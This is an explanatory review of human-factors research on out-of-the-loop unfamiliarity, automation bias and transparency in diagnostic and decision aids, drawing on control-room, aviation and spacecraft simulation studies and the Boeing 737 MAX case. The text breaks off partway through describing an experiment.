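# Out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity and distrust in automated decision support: why opaque AI advice can degrade operator performance

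## Operators, diagnostic aids and what being out of the loop means

Out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity (OOTLUF) is an operator's loss of touch with a process, and with the automation that helps run it, caused by letting the automation do the work. The term comes from the engineering psychologist Christopher Wickens. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, first met the problem in cockpits, where autopilots had taken over much of the flying. A related problem arises when a machine only gives advice, because a person still has to decide, sometimes on advice whose basis no one present can see.

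A control-room crew at a nuclear power plant might get several alarms within a minute: pressure in the cooling system is falling, a tank level has dropped, and a drain sump in the reactor building is filling. A screen displays "coolant leak, loop 2", where loop 2 is one of the plant's pipe circuits. The screen does not show which readings led to this diagnosis or how often such diagnoses are wrong.

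The shift supervisor is the operator, who supervises the process and is responsible for acting on it. The software behind the screen is a diagnostic aid, which shows the operator what is probably wrong. If it also displayed "isolate loop 2", it would be a decision aid. The leak is a fault in the process, whereas an aid failure is when the aid gives wrong advice or none. Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, also counts it as a failure when automation does something its user did not expect, even if nothing in it has broken.

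If the leak is really in loop 3 and the crew shut off loop 2, they have accepted wrong advice, which is misuse. If the line is correct and they blame it on a bad sensor, that is disuse. They can also reach the right answer too late for it to help.

Trust is the operator's attitude towards the aid, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance (some authors call it dependence) is what the operator does with the advice, so it has to be measured from behaviour. According to Wickens, the two are positively but often weakly correlated. People who trust a machine may still do the job by hand because they enjoy it, and people who distrust one will use it when they are overloaded or when management insists. A study that reports only trust therefore doesn't show what the crew would do about loop 2.

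Calibration is the match between trust or reliance and how often the aid is right. Good aids make calibration hard to learn from experience because they are rarely wrong. If an aid is wrong once in a thousand diagnoses, a crew that sees ten diagnoses a year would wait a century, on average, for its first wrong one. Wickens borrows Nassim Taleb's phrase "black swan" for failures so rare that the typical user never encounters one and does not expect to.

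### How much the machine takes over

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered designers a four-stage scheme for deciding which functions to automate and how far to automate them.

| Stage | What the machine does | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering information | Directs attention to some signals over others | Puts the falling pressure at the top of the alarm list |
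| Diagnosis | Works out what the signals mean | Displays "coolant leak, loop 2" |
| Choice | Recommends what to do | Displays "isolate loop 2" |
| Action | Does it | Closes the valves |

Each stage can be automated to different levels. At the choice stage, a lower-level aid lists several possible actions, and a higher-level one suggests a single action, which the crew can accept or reject. In both cases, nothing happens until somebody acts on the advice. At a still higher level, the machine carries out its action unless the crew vetoes it, so the valves close if nobody objects in time. At the highest level, the machine acts without anyone's consent.

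Stage and level together determine the degree of automation, meaning how much of the work the machine takes over. Wickens holds that a higher degree helps more when the automation works and does more harm when it fails.

### What the crew no longer knows

Researchers commonly describe being in touch with a process as situation awareness. Mica Endsley's 1995 definition gives it three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and predicting what comes next. In the control room, the supervisor sees that pressure is falling while the sump fills, understands that water is escaping from the cooling system, and predicts that the pumps will soon run short.

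Wickens defines OOTLUF as a loss at the lower two of Endsley's levels. People look less at the process once automation handles it (complacency), or follow the automation's advice without looking at the data behind it (automation bias). They also don't understand what the automation is doing when it fails, so they intervene wrongly, late or not at all. Wickens's version of the second level differs slightly from Endsley's because it is mostly about understanding the automation rather than the situation as a whole.

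"Unfamiliarity" can mean several conditions, and a remedy for one may not help with another. A crew may not know the present state of the plant because nobody has checked loop 2 since the shift began. It may know the plant's state but not how the aid behaves, for instance that the software reports a leak when a pressure sensor fails. Or it may have lost the skill to work without the aid, and be unable to find a leak even with every reading available. A better display might help the crew follow the plant's present state, but it will not by itself restore a skill that has faded over years.

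Opacity also has several forms. The operator may be unable to see the aid's state, such as whether it is still reading the sensors or has frozen on a diagnosis from two minutes ago. The operator may not know the aid's reasons, such as why it settled on a leak and ruled out a stuck valve. The aid's reliability may also be unknown, so the operator can't judge how likely a given diagnosis is to be wrong. Transparency is any display or instruction that lets the operator see these things. Wickens's examples include showing the raw data, explaining a particular decision, displaying a figure such as "70% confident", and teaching people beforehand how the automation works and when it fails. These methods are not interchangeable. For example, "Coolant leak, loop 2 (70%)" shows the crew that the diagnosis may be wrong, but not what to check.

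Opacity is a property of the aid as presented to the operator, and unfamiliarity is a condition of the operator, so either can occur without the other. A veteran may know very well how an opaque aid tends to behave, while a crew that never opens a transparent aid's explanation screen may remain unfamiliar with it.

### From autopilots to the ironies of automation

The phrase is older than most of the research. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, trace it to a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, in which Willard Meilander described leaving the controller "out of the loop" while a computer directed the planes.

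Early experiments tested whether people notice a change in a system sooner when they control it or when they watch an autopilot control it. Young had found that monitors took two to five times as long as controllers to detect a change, but Ephrath had found that monitors did better. Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection*, tried to resolve this conflict with five students in flight training. The students either steered a cursor after a moving target or watched an autopilot do it. From time to time the joystick, which had mostly set the cursor's speed, began to set its acceleration instead. The students had to press a trigger when they noticed the change, and after six seconds the handling returned to normal.

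They were clearly faster when they were steering, but not more accurate. With no other task to do, they caught about 48 per cent of the changes while steering and about 69 per cent while monitoring, with slightly more false alarms while monitoring. Wickens and Kessel still judged steering the better mode overall, since a late detection may be of little use in an aircraft. But the result is weaker evidence that monitors lose touch with the system than its later reputation suggests.

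The follow-up study, *The Internal Model*, provides stronger evidence. Kessel and Wickens put eighteen students into separate groups, so that nobody could bring practice at steering into the first monitoring sessions. This time the controllers were both faster and more accurate than the monitors, and their advantage on a combined score was roughly five times that in the earlier study. The groups then changed tasks. Students who had first steered became better monitors than students who had only monitored, while practice at monitoring gave later controllers a small advantage that disappeared within a day. Kessel and Wickens proposed that people who steer see how the system responds to each of their inputs and so build a more precise internal model, which is a learned expectation of how the system responds.

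Their other suggestion, that controllers also feel the change through the hand, has less support. Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, a review for the research organisation MITRE, notes that detection did not suffer when Kessel and Wickens later took the resistance out of the joystick. Gawron also compares the whole series with a 1977 study by Ephrath and Curry, in which fifteen professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft. They missed failures only on the axis they were flying by hand, never on the one the autopilot was flying. Gawron suggests that controlling helps detection when the task is simple, as with the cursor, and hinders it when the task is as demanding as a landing. That seems plausible, though the experiments also differed in other ways, including who took part.

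None of this involved advice, but Gawron describes an experiment much closer to control-room work, by Kerstholt and Passenier (2000), in which thirty maritime students dealt with disturbances on a ship. One version of the support system made the students enter values from the troubled subsystems before it gave a diagnosis, while the other gave the same advice without requiring those entries. Students with the fully automatic version took more wrong actions. When the experimenters removed the support, the students who had used the interactive version solved problems in a more structured way.

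Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, joined these strands with an argument from process control. It starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates everything that can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, including watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, describe an irony in this sense as a solution that worsens the problem it was meant to reduce.

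Bainbridge argues that taking over is hard because automation removes the practice that made operators good at it. Manual timing deteriorates without use. Operators can easily recall knowledge of the plant only if they use it often, and they develop it only by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need to know the plant's current state when they take over. Experienced operators keep this in mind as a set of predictions and partly made decisions, more than as a list of readings, and it takes time to build. Manual operators would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who has only been watching and must suddenly act fast has very little information to act on.

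Monitoring is no easier. Vigilance research had found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not help, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer is used because it decides faster and on more dimensions than a person can, the person cannot check it in real time and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge, writing about ordinary process computers, calls this an impossible task and proposes that the computer decide by methods, and at a rate, that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. Otherwise the computer's reasons are hidden, and an operator who disagrees cannot trace back through the decision to the point of disagreement.

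Bainbridge discusses advice only briefly, arguing that people who follow it react more slowly and in a less integrated way than people who work out the steps themselves, and that they get no practice in thinking. Bainbridge also cites a report by Ephrath in which computer aiding made performance worse because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. Bainbridge's paper contains no new experiment. The strength of its argument comes from combining what was known about skill, memory and attention, and it leaves open how large any of these effects would be in a working control room.

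### Which loop the operator is out of

Endsley and Kiris treated the idea more formally in 1995, but researchers still did not agree on its meaning. Merat and colleagues, writing for an international working group on automated driving, report that even the group's specialists disagreed fundamentally about what "the loop" was. Some authors use "out of the loop" to mean that the driver's hands are off the wheel, and others to mean that the driver is not paying attention. The group agreed to define drivers as in the loop if they control the vehicle and monitor the situation, on the loop if they only monitor, and out of the loop if they do not monitor, whether or not they are steering. It treats these states as regions of a continuum and offers the definition only for driving.

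Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, similarly distinguish a control loop from an information loop. In a control loop, readings come in from sensors and instructions go back to the machinery. An information loop is the everyday kind, in which a colleague keeps someone "in the loop". Wilson and colleagues think the loop metaphor is misleading for decision systems, because the decision does not normally return to the source of the information. This objection is weaker in a control room, where the crew closes a valve and then watches the pressure respond.

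Under this distinction, a crew with a diagnostic aid stays in the control loop, since its members still operate every valve, but they can drop out of the information loop by reading "coolant leak, loop 2" and no longer looking at the gauges. Under Merat and colleagues' definition, if it is extended from driving to this case, they would be out of the loop while still operating the controls. Results from autopilot studies, where people lose both loops at once, therefore apply only partly to diagnostic aids.

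Researchers disagree about why operators with such aids sometimes do worse. One explanation is that the crew cannot see why the aid points to loop 2, and so cannot tell a good diagnosis from a bad one. Another is that the crew has delegated too much of the decision, and would lose track of the situation even if it could see the aid's reasoning. A third is that distrust does more harm, because crews ignore or switch off an aid that was right. Jamieson and Skraaning are sceptical of such explanations. They argue that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that researchers should study the problems designers face in real situations rather than artificial ones.

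## The view that hidden reasoning is the cause

The crew reading "coolant leak, loop 2" gets a diagnosis but nothing to check it against. On one view, this opacity is the main reason operators follow bad advice, reject good advice and act late. If so, a display that showed the machine's reasoning would solve much of the problem without reducing the amount of work the machine does.

The view's best-known advocates hold a qualified version of it. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, traces out-of-the-loop accidents to poor displays combined with lapses of vigilance, complacency and a loss of mental engagement. Wickens recommends both transparency and giving the machine less to do. They agree that opacity causes harm of its own, and that operators who see more will cope better when the automation fails.

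Nuclear plants may soon have to decide how far operators need to understand the logic behind automated advice. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, expect this to be a key question for a support system under development at Idaho National Laboratory. The system diagnoses faults and recommends responses but leaves every action to the crew.

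### How a bare diagnosis leads to a late response

Without an aid, the crew would compare possible causes of the falling pressure, the tank level and the filling sump, but here it starts from the aid's answer. Endsley argues that people anchor on a machine's recommendation and only then gather information to agree or disagree with it, which favours evidence that fits the recommendation. The crew sees the pressure in loop 2 falling and feels reassured, although a leak in loop 3 would produce the same reading if the loops are connected.

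Anchoring makes the human check on an aid less independent than it looks. Suppose an aid gets one diagnosis in 100 wrong, and a crew working from the raw readings would miss one in ten of those errors. One diagnosis in 1,000 would then be wrong without the crew noticing. If the crew instead starts from the aid's answer and therefore misses half of the errors, the figure rises to one in 200, even though the aid and the crew's knowledge of the plant are the same.

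The operator then stops sampling the evidence. *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making* (1994) reports an experiment in which people examined fewer pieces of information when an automated decision maker displayed high confidence. The higher its stated confidence, the more likely they were to accept a wrong decision. This supports the mechanism, but it also suggests that transparency does not always help, since a confidence figure is a form of transparency and a high one seems to have encouraged people to check less. Advocates of transparency therefore have some reason to prefer displays that direct people to the evidence.

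An operator who has stopped looking for causes becomes what Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, call a passive information processor. This operator observes what another operator or a computer does, tries to understand it, and accepts or rejects it. The operator still scans the displays but no longer plans, decides or chooses responses. Kaber and Endsley think people who skip that work have a poorer grasp of how the process is changing. When they have to step in, they understand too little to recover the process well.

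The description fits advice only in part, since a crew with a diagnostic aid still chooses what to do and closes the valves. But a crew that accepts "loop 2" without working anything out is deciding very little. The argument also depends on opacity having an effect of its own here. A crew that sees the aid's reasons can look for a weak step in them, but a crew that sees only the conclusion must either accept it or start again from the raw readings, which it may not have time to do with several alarms sounding.

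According to Endsley, people use a mental model to direct their attention to the relevant facts, combine them and predict what comes next. The crew needs one model of the plant and another of the aid. The plant model goes out of date because nobody is updating it with new readings. The model of the aid may have been poor from the start, because the crew has seen only the aid's outputs. Endsley says machine learning makes the aid harder to understand because it leaves no distinct rules to inspect, even developers often do not know which features the system uses, and a system that keeps learning can stop behaving as its users remember.

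People could compensate if they knew they had lost track. Endsley notes that those who believe their awareness is poor tend to act cautiously and look for more information. But Endsley's meta-analysis of 37 studies found a very poor correlation between how aware people thought they were and how aware they were when tested, so a crew with an outdated understanding of the plant may still feel well informed.

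The damage appears when the advice is wrong or missing. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines MD-80 crashed on take-off from Detroit with its flaps and slats wrongly set, and only one person aboard survived. The system meant to warn of this mistake had failed, and Kaber and Endsley say that the crew relied on it and did not check the settings by hand. Such a system is close to a diagnostic aid, because its silence implies that nothing is wrong, but it is also silent when it has failed. Either a light showing the failure or a manual check might have saved the flight, so the accident doesn't show whether opacity or reliance was the deeper fault.

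The delay also appeared in a 1995 accident, when the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, entered "R" into the flight computer to select a beacon called Rozo. In the computer's database, R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft banked away from Cali. According to Endsley's reconstruction in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, the crew took over a minute to notice and then spent several minutes trying to understand what had happened. They turned back towards their course but kept descending, apparently with no idea how close the ground was, and hit a mountain. Endsley's slides list the questions pilots ask in such moments, including "What is it doing now?" and "Why is it doing that?" The computer was steering the aircraft, so Cali is mainly evidence about automatic control. But a control-room crew would lose time similarly if it had to reconstruct a diagnosis after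 the plant had stopped behaving as the diagnosis implied.

Endsley also cites a review of aviation accidents and incidents involving automation, which found that inadequate understanding and poor transparency were two of the biggest factors. This evidence is relevant, but accident files leave out the flights on which an equally confused crew landed safely, so they can't show how much confusion raises the risk.

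### Where distrust comes in

In this account, the operator believes the aid too readily. Hidden reasoning can also make an operator trust an aid too little, because an operator who cannot see the aid's reasons can judge it only by its past successes and errors.

Suppose an aid makes 100 diagnoses and gets 90 right. All ten errors fall among the 20 diagnoses it makes while pumps are starting up, when one of its pressure sensors reads too low. A crew that cannot see which readings the aid used knows only that it is right nine times in ten. If the crew accepts every diagnosis, it follows ten wrong ones. If it distrusts the aid because of its errors and accepts half of the diagnoses at random, it can expect to follow five wrong ones and reject 45 right ones. If it accepts nine in ten at random to match the aid's record, it can expect to follow nine wrong ones and reject nine right ones. A crew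 that can see when a diagnosis depends on the faulty sensor can investigate those 20 and accept the other 80, which are all right.

A crew that sees only the conclusions of a usually correct aid, and has no other evidence, makes the fewest errors by accepting all of its advice. If all errors are equally serious, some of what researchers call complacency could therefore be reasonable. But errors are rarely equally serious. Shutting off the wrong loop once might be worse than ignoring many correct diagnoses, and in that case wariness is reasonable too. Without seeing the aid's reasoning, though, neither a trusting crew nor a wary one can tell which advice to doubt.

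Wickens treats over-trust and under-trust as two ways of failing to match trust to the automation's reliability. People who trust it too much become complacent and prone to automation bias, while those who trust it too little ignore it or turn it off. Transparency should help both groups, because it gives them more than the automation's overall record to judge it by.

Skraaning and colleagues object to presenting transparency simply as an answer to the trust problem, because trust has many sources unrelated to what a system discloses and designers expect transparency to do more than calibrate trust. In the leak example, an explanation that mentions the filling sump may remind the supervisor to check it, which would be useful even if the supervisor's opinion of the software did not change.

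### An experiment on passive decision-making

The study most often cited for the passive-processing step is by Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants worked on a car-navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. Endsley and Kiris compared five levels of control:

- The participant navigated without help.
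- The expert system made recommendations, and the participant decided.
- The expert system chose, but needed the participant's consent to go ahead.
- The expert system went ahead unless the participant vetoed its choice.
- The expert system decided alone.

The expert system then failed, and participants had to make the decisions themselves. Endsley and Kiris measured how long they took and tested their situation awareness. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Participants in the automated conditions perceived the basic facts about as well as those navigating by hand, but understood less well what those facts meant for the task.

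Endsley and Kiris considered several possible reasons for such a loss: lapses of vigilance and complacency, changes in the feedback people receive, and a shift from active to passive processing. They concluded that the shift to passive processing was the most likely. The pattern of scores fits this explanation, since people who had simply stopped looking should also have done worse on the basic facts. It is still an inference, because nobody measured passivity directly.

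The experiment has two limitations as evidence about advice. The expert system made the decisions at the higher levels of control, so only the lower levels resemble a diagnostic or decision aid. Also, participants had to decide quickly after the expert system had failed, whereas a control-room crew has to notice that a recommendation is wrong while the system is still running.

The larger difficulty is that Endsley and Kiris varied how much say people had in the decision, not opacity on its own. We therefore can't tell whether people lost track because the expert system's reasoning was hidden or because they had no need to reason themselves. People can be passive even when an answer is fully explained, as when a student reads a worked solution in a mathematics textbook without thinking it through. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving two groups the same aid with the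 same authority, showing its reasons to only one group, and then making the aid fail. The group that saw the reasons should recover better if opacity causes the damage, but only about as well as the other group if passivity is enough to cause it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-known case of hidden automation is a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, which Skraaning and colleagues examine for lessons about nuclear plants. The function acted on the aircraft and gave the pilots no advice to accept or reject, but the case is relevant here because the designers deliberately hid the function.

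Boeing had fitted the older 737 design with larger engines, which had to sit further forward and higher on the wing. This made it easier to pitch the nose up too steeply and risk a stall. Boeing wanted the new model to handle like earlier 737s, partly because retraining pilots is expensive. It therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that worked while the pilot was flying by hand. When a sensor indicated that the aircraft's angle was too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail and pushed the nose down.

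Faulty sensors triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in 2019. The system forced the nose of each aircraft down, and both crashed, killing everyone aboard. The pilots could have countered it by trimming the stabiliser by hand, but nothing in the cockpit showed that MCAS was active or what it was meant to do. Neither the operations manual nor the training for pilots moving to the new model mentioned it.

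Boeing considered a light to alert pilots when MCAS had failed, but later merged it into the failure indicator for another system. Emails show requests to remove MCAS from the manual and training material. Boeing's meeting minutes recorded a warning that emphasizing MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification and training. The Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, went along with this. Skraaning and colleagues think that seeing into the automation could have helped the pilots tremendously.

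It probably could have, though opacity was only one of several failures. Skraaning and colleagues wonder whether MCAS might have been safe, hidden or not, if it had compared several sensors, if the sensors had been maintained with fewer errors, and if the cockpit had not overloaded the pilots. The Ethiopian crash is also harder to attribute to secrecy because, by some accounts, Boeing had disclosed MCAS to pilots after the earlier Lion Air crash. But knowing that a function exists may not help a crew much if they can't see it operating.

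Hidden automation is not always a mistake. Electronic stability control in cars corrects skids silently and saves thousands of lives a year, and Skraaning and colleagues see little technical reason to make drivers watch it work. The difference may be that drivers almost never have to counteract stability control, whereas the 737 MAX pilots had to recognise and overcome a misfiring MCAS within minutes. By that reasoning, diagnostic aids are more like MCAS, because the decision is left to the crew so that they can catch the aid's mistakes.

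### What a transparent aid would show

Designers need more specific guidance than "show the operator more." The most influential attempt to provide it is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014. They developed it for soldiers working with software agents, which are programs that plan or recommend with some independence. The model adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to describe what an operator should be able to perceive, understand and predict about the agent.

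| Level | What the operator should learn | What the screen might add in the leak example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the aid is doing now, and its aims and plans | "Diagnosing pressure loss. Current finding: coolant leak, loop 2. Sensor data 5 seconds old." |
| 2 | Why, including the facts and constraints it weighed | "Loop 2 flow does not balance. Sump is filling. Stuck valve ruled out: valve position normal." |
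| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain it is | "Tank reaches low limit in 9 minutes if loop 2 stays open. Confidence 70%; main alternative is loop 3." |

The levels are cumulative, so a level 3 display also contains the information from levels 1 and 2. Level 1 lets the supervisor see that the software has not frozen on an old diagnosis. Level 2 gives a crew member something to check, such as whether the valve-position sensor is working. Level 3 shows how long the crew has for that check and which other loop to look at first.

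In this example, the 70 per cent figure is much more useful when the screen also shows the reasons and the main alternative, because the crew then knows that checking loop 3 is the quickest way to settle the doubt.

The model is a proposal about what to display, and whether displays built on it improve performance has to be tested separately. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) found that access to an agent's reasoning reduced complacency in one experiment but had little effect in another. Skraaning and colleagues do not think researchers have validated the model.

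Endsley's own list of what people need to see also includes how well the system is performing, whether it can handle the current situation and upcoming ones, and which functions the system currently performs. Endsley also separates explanations from real-time transparency. An explanation helps someone build a mental model of the system over time, but people who must decide quickly may have no time to study one. They need the important points already on the display, which also helps when a learning system has changed since they last trained on it.

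How much a crew needs to understand about a system is debatable. Skraaning and colleagues sketch a middle position for future plants, in which operators would get a simplified rationale, enough to justify relying on the system without fully understanding how it works. That seems more realistic than full understanding when even the system's developers cannot interpret it. But a simplified rationale could leave out whatever made the diagnosis wrong.

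Wickens makes a more direct case for transparency by comparing it with automating less, which limits the harm of a failure but gives up some of the everyday benefit. Wickens calls this trade-off "no free lunch". Transparency might avoid it, because the aid does the same work while the operator sees more of that work. Wickens asks whether transparency could be a free lunch, and calls it one of the great successes of research on how people work with automation.

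A review of 15 studies by Wickens and colleagues supports this view. In 12 of them, transparency reduced the harm caused by automation failures, and in some it eliminated the harm. None found that transparency made failures worse.

This is the best evidence for the view, and it is fairly good. If transparency had no effect, we would expect some studies to show the opposite effect by chance, and none did. But a tally gives small and large studies the same weight and doesn't measure the size of the benefit. It also combines very different remedies, from raw data to instruction before use, so a control-room designer with space for one more panel can't use it to decide what the panel should show.

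The tally also does not by itself establish the claim about causes, because a remedy can work without reversing what caused the problem. An aid that displays its raw data lets the crew see more, but it also gives them the task of checking the aid's work. If crews with such a display cope better with a wrong diagnosis, it might be because the reasoning is no longer hidden or because checking has made them active again.

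Wickens considers transparency insufficient on its own and also advises designers of safety-critical systems to resist very high degrees of automation. Wickens adds that transparent displays must stay simple so that they do not increase the operator's workload or draw attention away from the process. Endsley concedes that even when a system is transparent, people who rely on it may have their attention elsewhere and miss a problem that needs them, particularly in continuous tasks such as driving or flying. For example, a supervisor who has turned to other alarms because the software is handling the leak will not read the software's reasons, however well the screen presents them.

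## The view that delegating too much of the decision is the cause

On this view, operators lose touch with a process because a machine has taken over too much of the decision, and a better display would not remove that cause. An aid that shows "coolant leak, loop 2" with every supporting reading has still made the diagnosis for the operator. Even an operator who reads the supporting evidence may be less prepared than one who worked out the diagnosis from it.

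The psychological argument rests on the generation effect, the finding that people remember what they produced themselves better than what someone gave them. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, summarizes this as "if you don't act, you can't remember". A crew that has to work out whether a fault is a leak or a stuck valve will look up the valve position, the flow in each loop and the sump level. If its diagnosis later proves wrong, it will still roughly remember those values. A crew that read the same values in an explanation may have accepted them and then forgotten them. If delegation is the main cause, operators should keep following wrong advice even when the contrary evidence is in front of them.

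### The lumberjack effect

As the degree of automation rises, routine performance improves but performance under failure gets worse. Wickens calls this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Workload also drops with more automation. The same change can cause both the benefit and the harm. A supervisor who no longer has to diagnose the leak has more attention for other alarms because less of it goes to the cooling system.

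Wickens illustrates the effect with a simulated robotic arm of the kind astronauts use. Participants moved a load past obstacles by hand, by hand with a line showing the correct path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. After the participants had practiced for several hours and completed six good trials, the experimenters disabled the proximity warning and fed in wrong coordinates, so that the line led into a table. The autopilot, which had produced the best routine performance, now produced the worst. The line alone had helped less but did little harm when it was wrong. Only the line resembles advice, so the experiment is stronger evidence about the danger of automatic control than about the danger of recommendations.

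The broader evidence comes from a 2014 meta-analysis by Wickens and three colleagues. They collected 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, ranked the conditions from least to most automated, and ranked the results according to which differences were statistically significant. For each experiment they calculated a rank correlation, which runs from +1, when an outcome always rises with the degree of automation, to −1, when it always falls.

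| Outcome | Experiments with data | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four trends are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, though the workload trend just missed the usual threshold for significance. The evidence is strongest for the benefit to routine performance. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two, which is weak evidence that lost awareness explains the other trends.

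The losses seemed to begin between aids that diagnose a problem and aids that choose the response. In the six experiments that compared automation on either side of that boundary, the correlation between degree of automation and routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The meta-analysis therefore recommends keeping operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a return to manual work is a serious concern. It doesn't endorse the simpler rule that a medium degree of automation is best, because each increase seemed to add some risk.

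These figures are limited evidence about advice. "Broke down" means the automation stopped and people had to do the task by hand. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness, so the −0.34 does not measure that behavior. The correlations show how consistently an outcome rises or falls, but not by how much. Participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students, and Jamieson and Skraaning, who work with nuclear simulators, dispute that the effect carries over to complex work settings.

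### Three aids for a spacecraft cabin

The two experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) match the control room more closely. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule, where valves could leak or stick and sensors could fail. They had to find each fault, order the right repair and keep the cabin stable for the minute the repair took.

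In the first experiment, 56 engineering students worked in four equal groups. One group had no aid. The second group's aid gave a diagnosis, the third's also listed recommended actions, and the fourth's also carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. Everyone first worked by hand for a 40-minute block. The three aided groups then worked three blocks with their aid and a last block without it. The experimenters told these groups that the aid was highly reliable but imperfect, and that they should check its diagnoses before ordering a repair.

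While the aids were right, students who used them found almost every fault at the first attempt, compared with about 91 per cent for those working by hand. Students with the strongest aid took about 21 seconds to order the correct repair, and those with the two weaker aids took about 28. All three aids gave the same diagnosis, so students with the strongest aid seem to have been faster because they accepted it sooner. Workload also fell most with the strongest aid.

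In the last block, without the aids, nobody had become worse at diagnosis. The only loss was in keeping the cabin stable by hand. Students who had used the strongest aid had become slightly worse at this since the first block, while those who had used either of the weaker aids had improved.

That result makes the boundary in the meta-analysis less certain. Only two of the six experiments that compared automation on both sides of it appear to have measured a return to manual work, and both came from this Berlin group. In this experiment, the aid that recommended actions did no more damage than the aid that only diagnosed. The loss appeared when the machine also carried out the actions, which a purely advisory aid never does.

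Complacency followed a similar pattern. Students in all three groups checked more than 90 per cent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. But for the most complicated faults, they also had to intervene in the system and watch what happened, and students with the strongest aid tended to skip this step.

Near the end of the aided blocks, each aid gave its first wrong diagnosis. Six of the 14 students with the diagnostic aid followed it, as did seven of the 14 who also received recommendations and five of the 14 with the most automated aid. Without an aid, one student in 14 got the same fault wrong. Receiving a diagnosis therefore made a large difference, but the experiment detected no effect of further automation. Groups of 14 are too small to rule out a moderate effect, but the result suggests that limiting an aid to diagnosis does not protect operators from following a wrong one.

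Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong advice had opened every reading they needed to refute it. They spent no longer on each reading than usual, whereas students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the eleven had looked at the readings without taking them in.

This is perhaps the best evidence that delegation does harm regardless of what the operator can see. The students could open the raw data with one click, knew how to interpret them, and had been told to check. A defender of transparency can reply that the aid never gave its reasons, and that an explanation pointing to the decisive reading might have made the students pay attention. Experiments that vary transparency both with and without a recommendation are a more direct test of that reply.

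### How the bias developed with use

The second experiment gave 88 students the strongest aid. They saw either five or 20 correct diagnoses from it before a wrong one at the end. Half of them also saw a wrong diagnosis at the start.

Students who had seen no failure trusted the aid more as the correct diagnoses accumulated, and nine of the 44 followed its wrong diagnosis. Only two of the 44 who had seen an early failure did so. The early failure sharply reduced trust, which took most of the session to recover. These students kept looking at about 97 per cent of the necessary readings even as their trust returned, compared with 92 per cent for the others. The number of correct diagnoses before the wrong one made no clear difference, as about 14 per cent of students followed the wrong advice after five and about 11 per cent after 20.

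The experimenters stopped the simulation as soon as each student had responded to the final diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who had followed the wrong advice, six had not checked all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not report them correctly, and one knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway. These numbers are very small, but they are consistent with the suspicion from the first experiment that people can open the readings without taking them in.

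Other experiments conflict on whether stronger advice makes performance worse. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder, in which pilots dealt with ice on the wings or tail. One aid identified the icing, and another also recommended a response. When the aids were wrong, pilots performed worse than with no aid, and the recommending aid did more harm, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar pattern in military command decisions in 2007. In a 2002 study by Lorenz and colleagues, by contrast, people whose aid would act unless they vetoed it checked more and coped better after a breakdown. The veto gave them a fixed period to check, which may have protected them from the haste that a confirm button encourages.

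### Sharing the work can be worse than dividing it

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found that having the operator and the machine work out the options together can backfire, although it is an obvious compromise if delegation is the problem. They split a task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and gave each part to the human, the computer or both. This produced ten levels, from manual control to full automation.

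Kaber and Endsley describe what appears to be the same experiment in their 1997 paper. Thirty students eliminated coloured boxes that drifted towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned rewards for each box they removed and lost points for each that reached the centre. They could not remove every box, so they needed a strategy. In some trials the automation failed three times, for a minute each, and the students had to work by hand. In others the experimenters froze the screen and asked the students what was happening.

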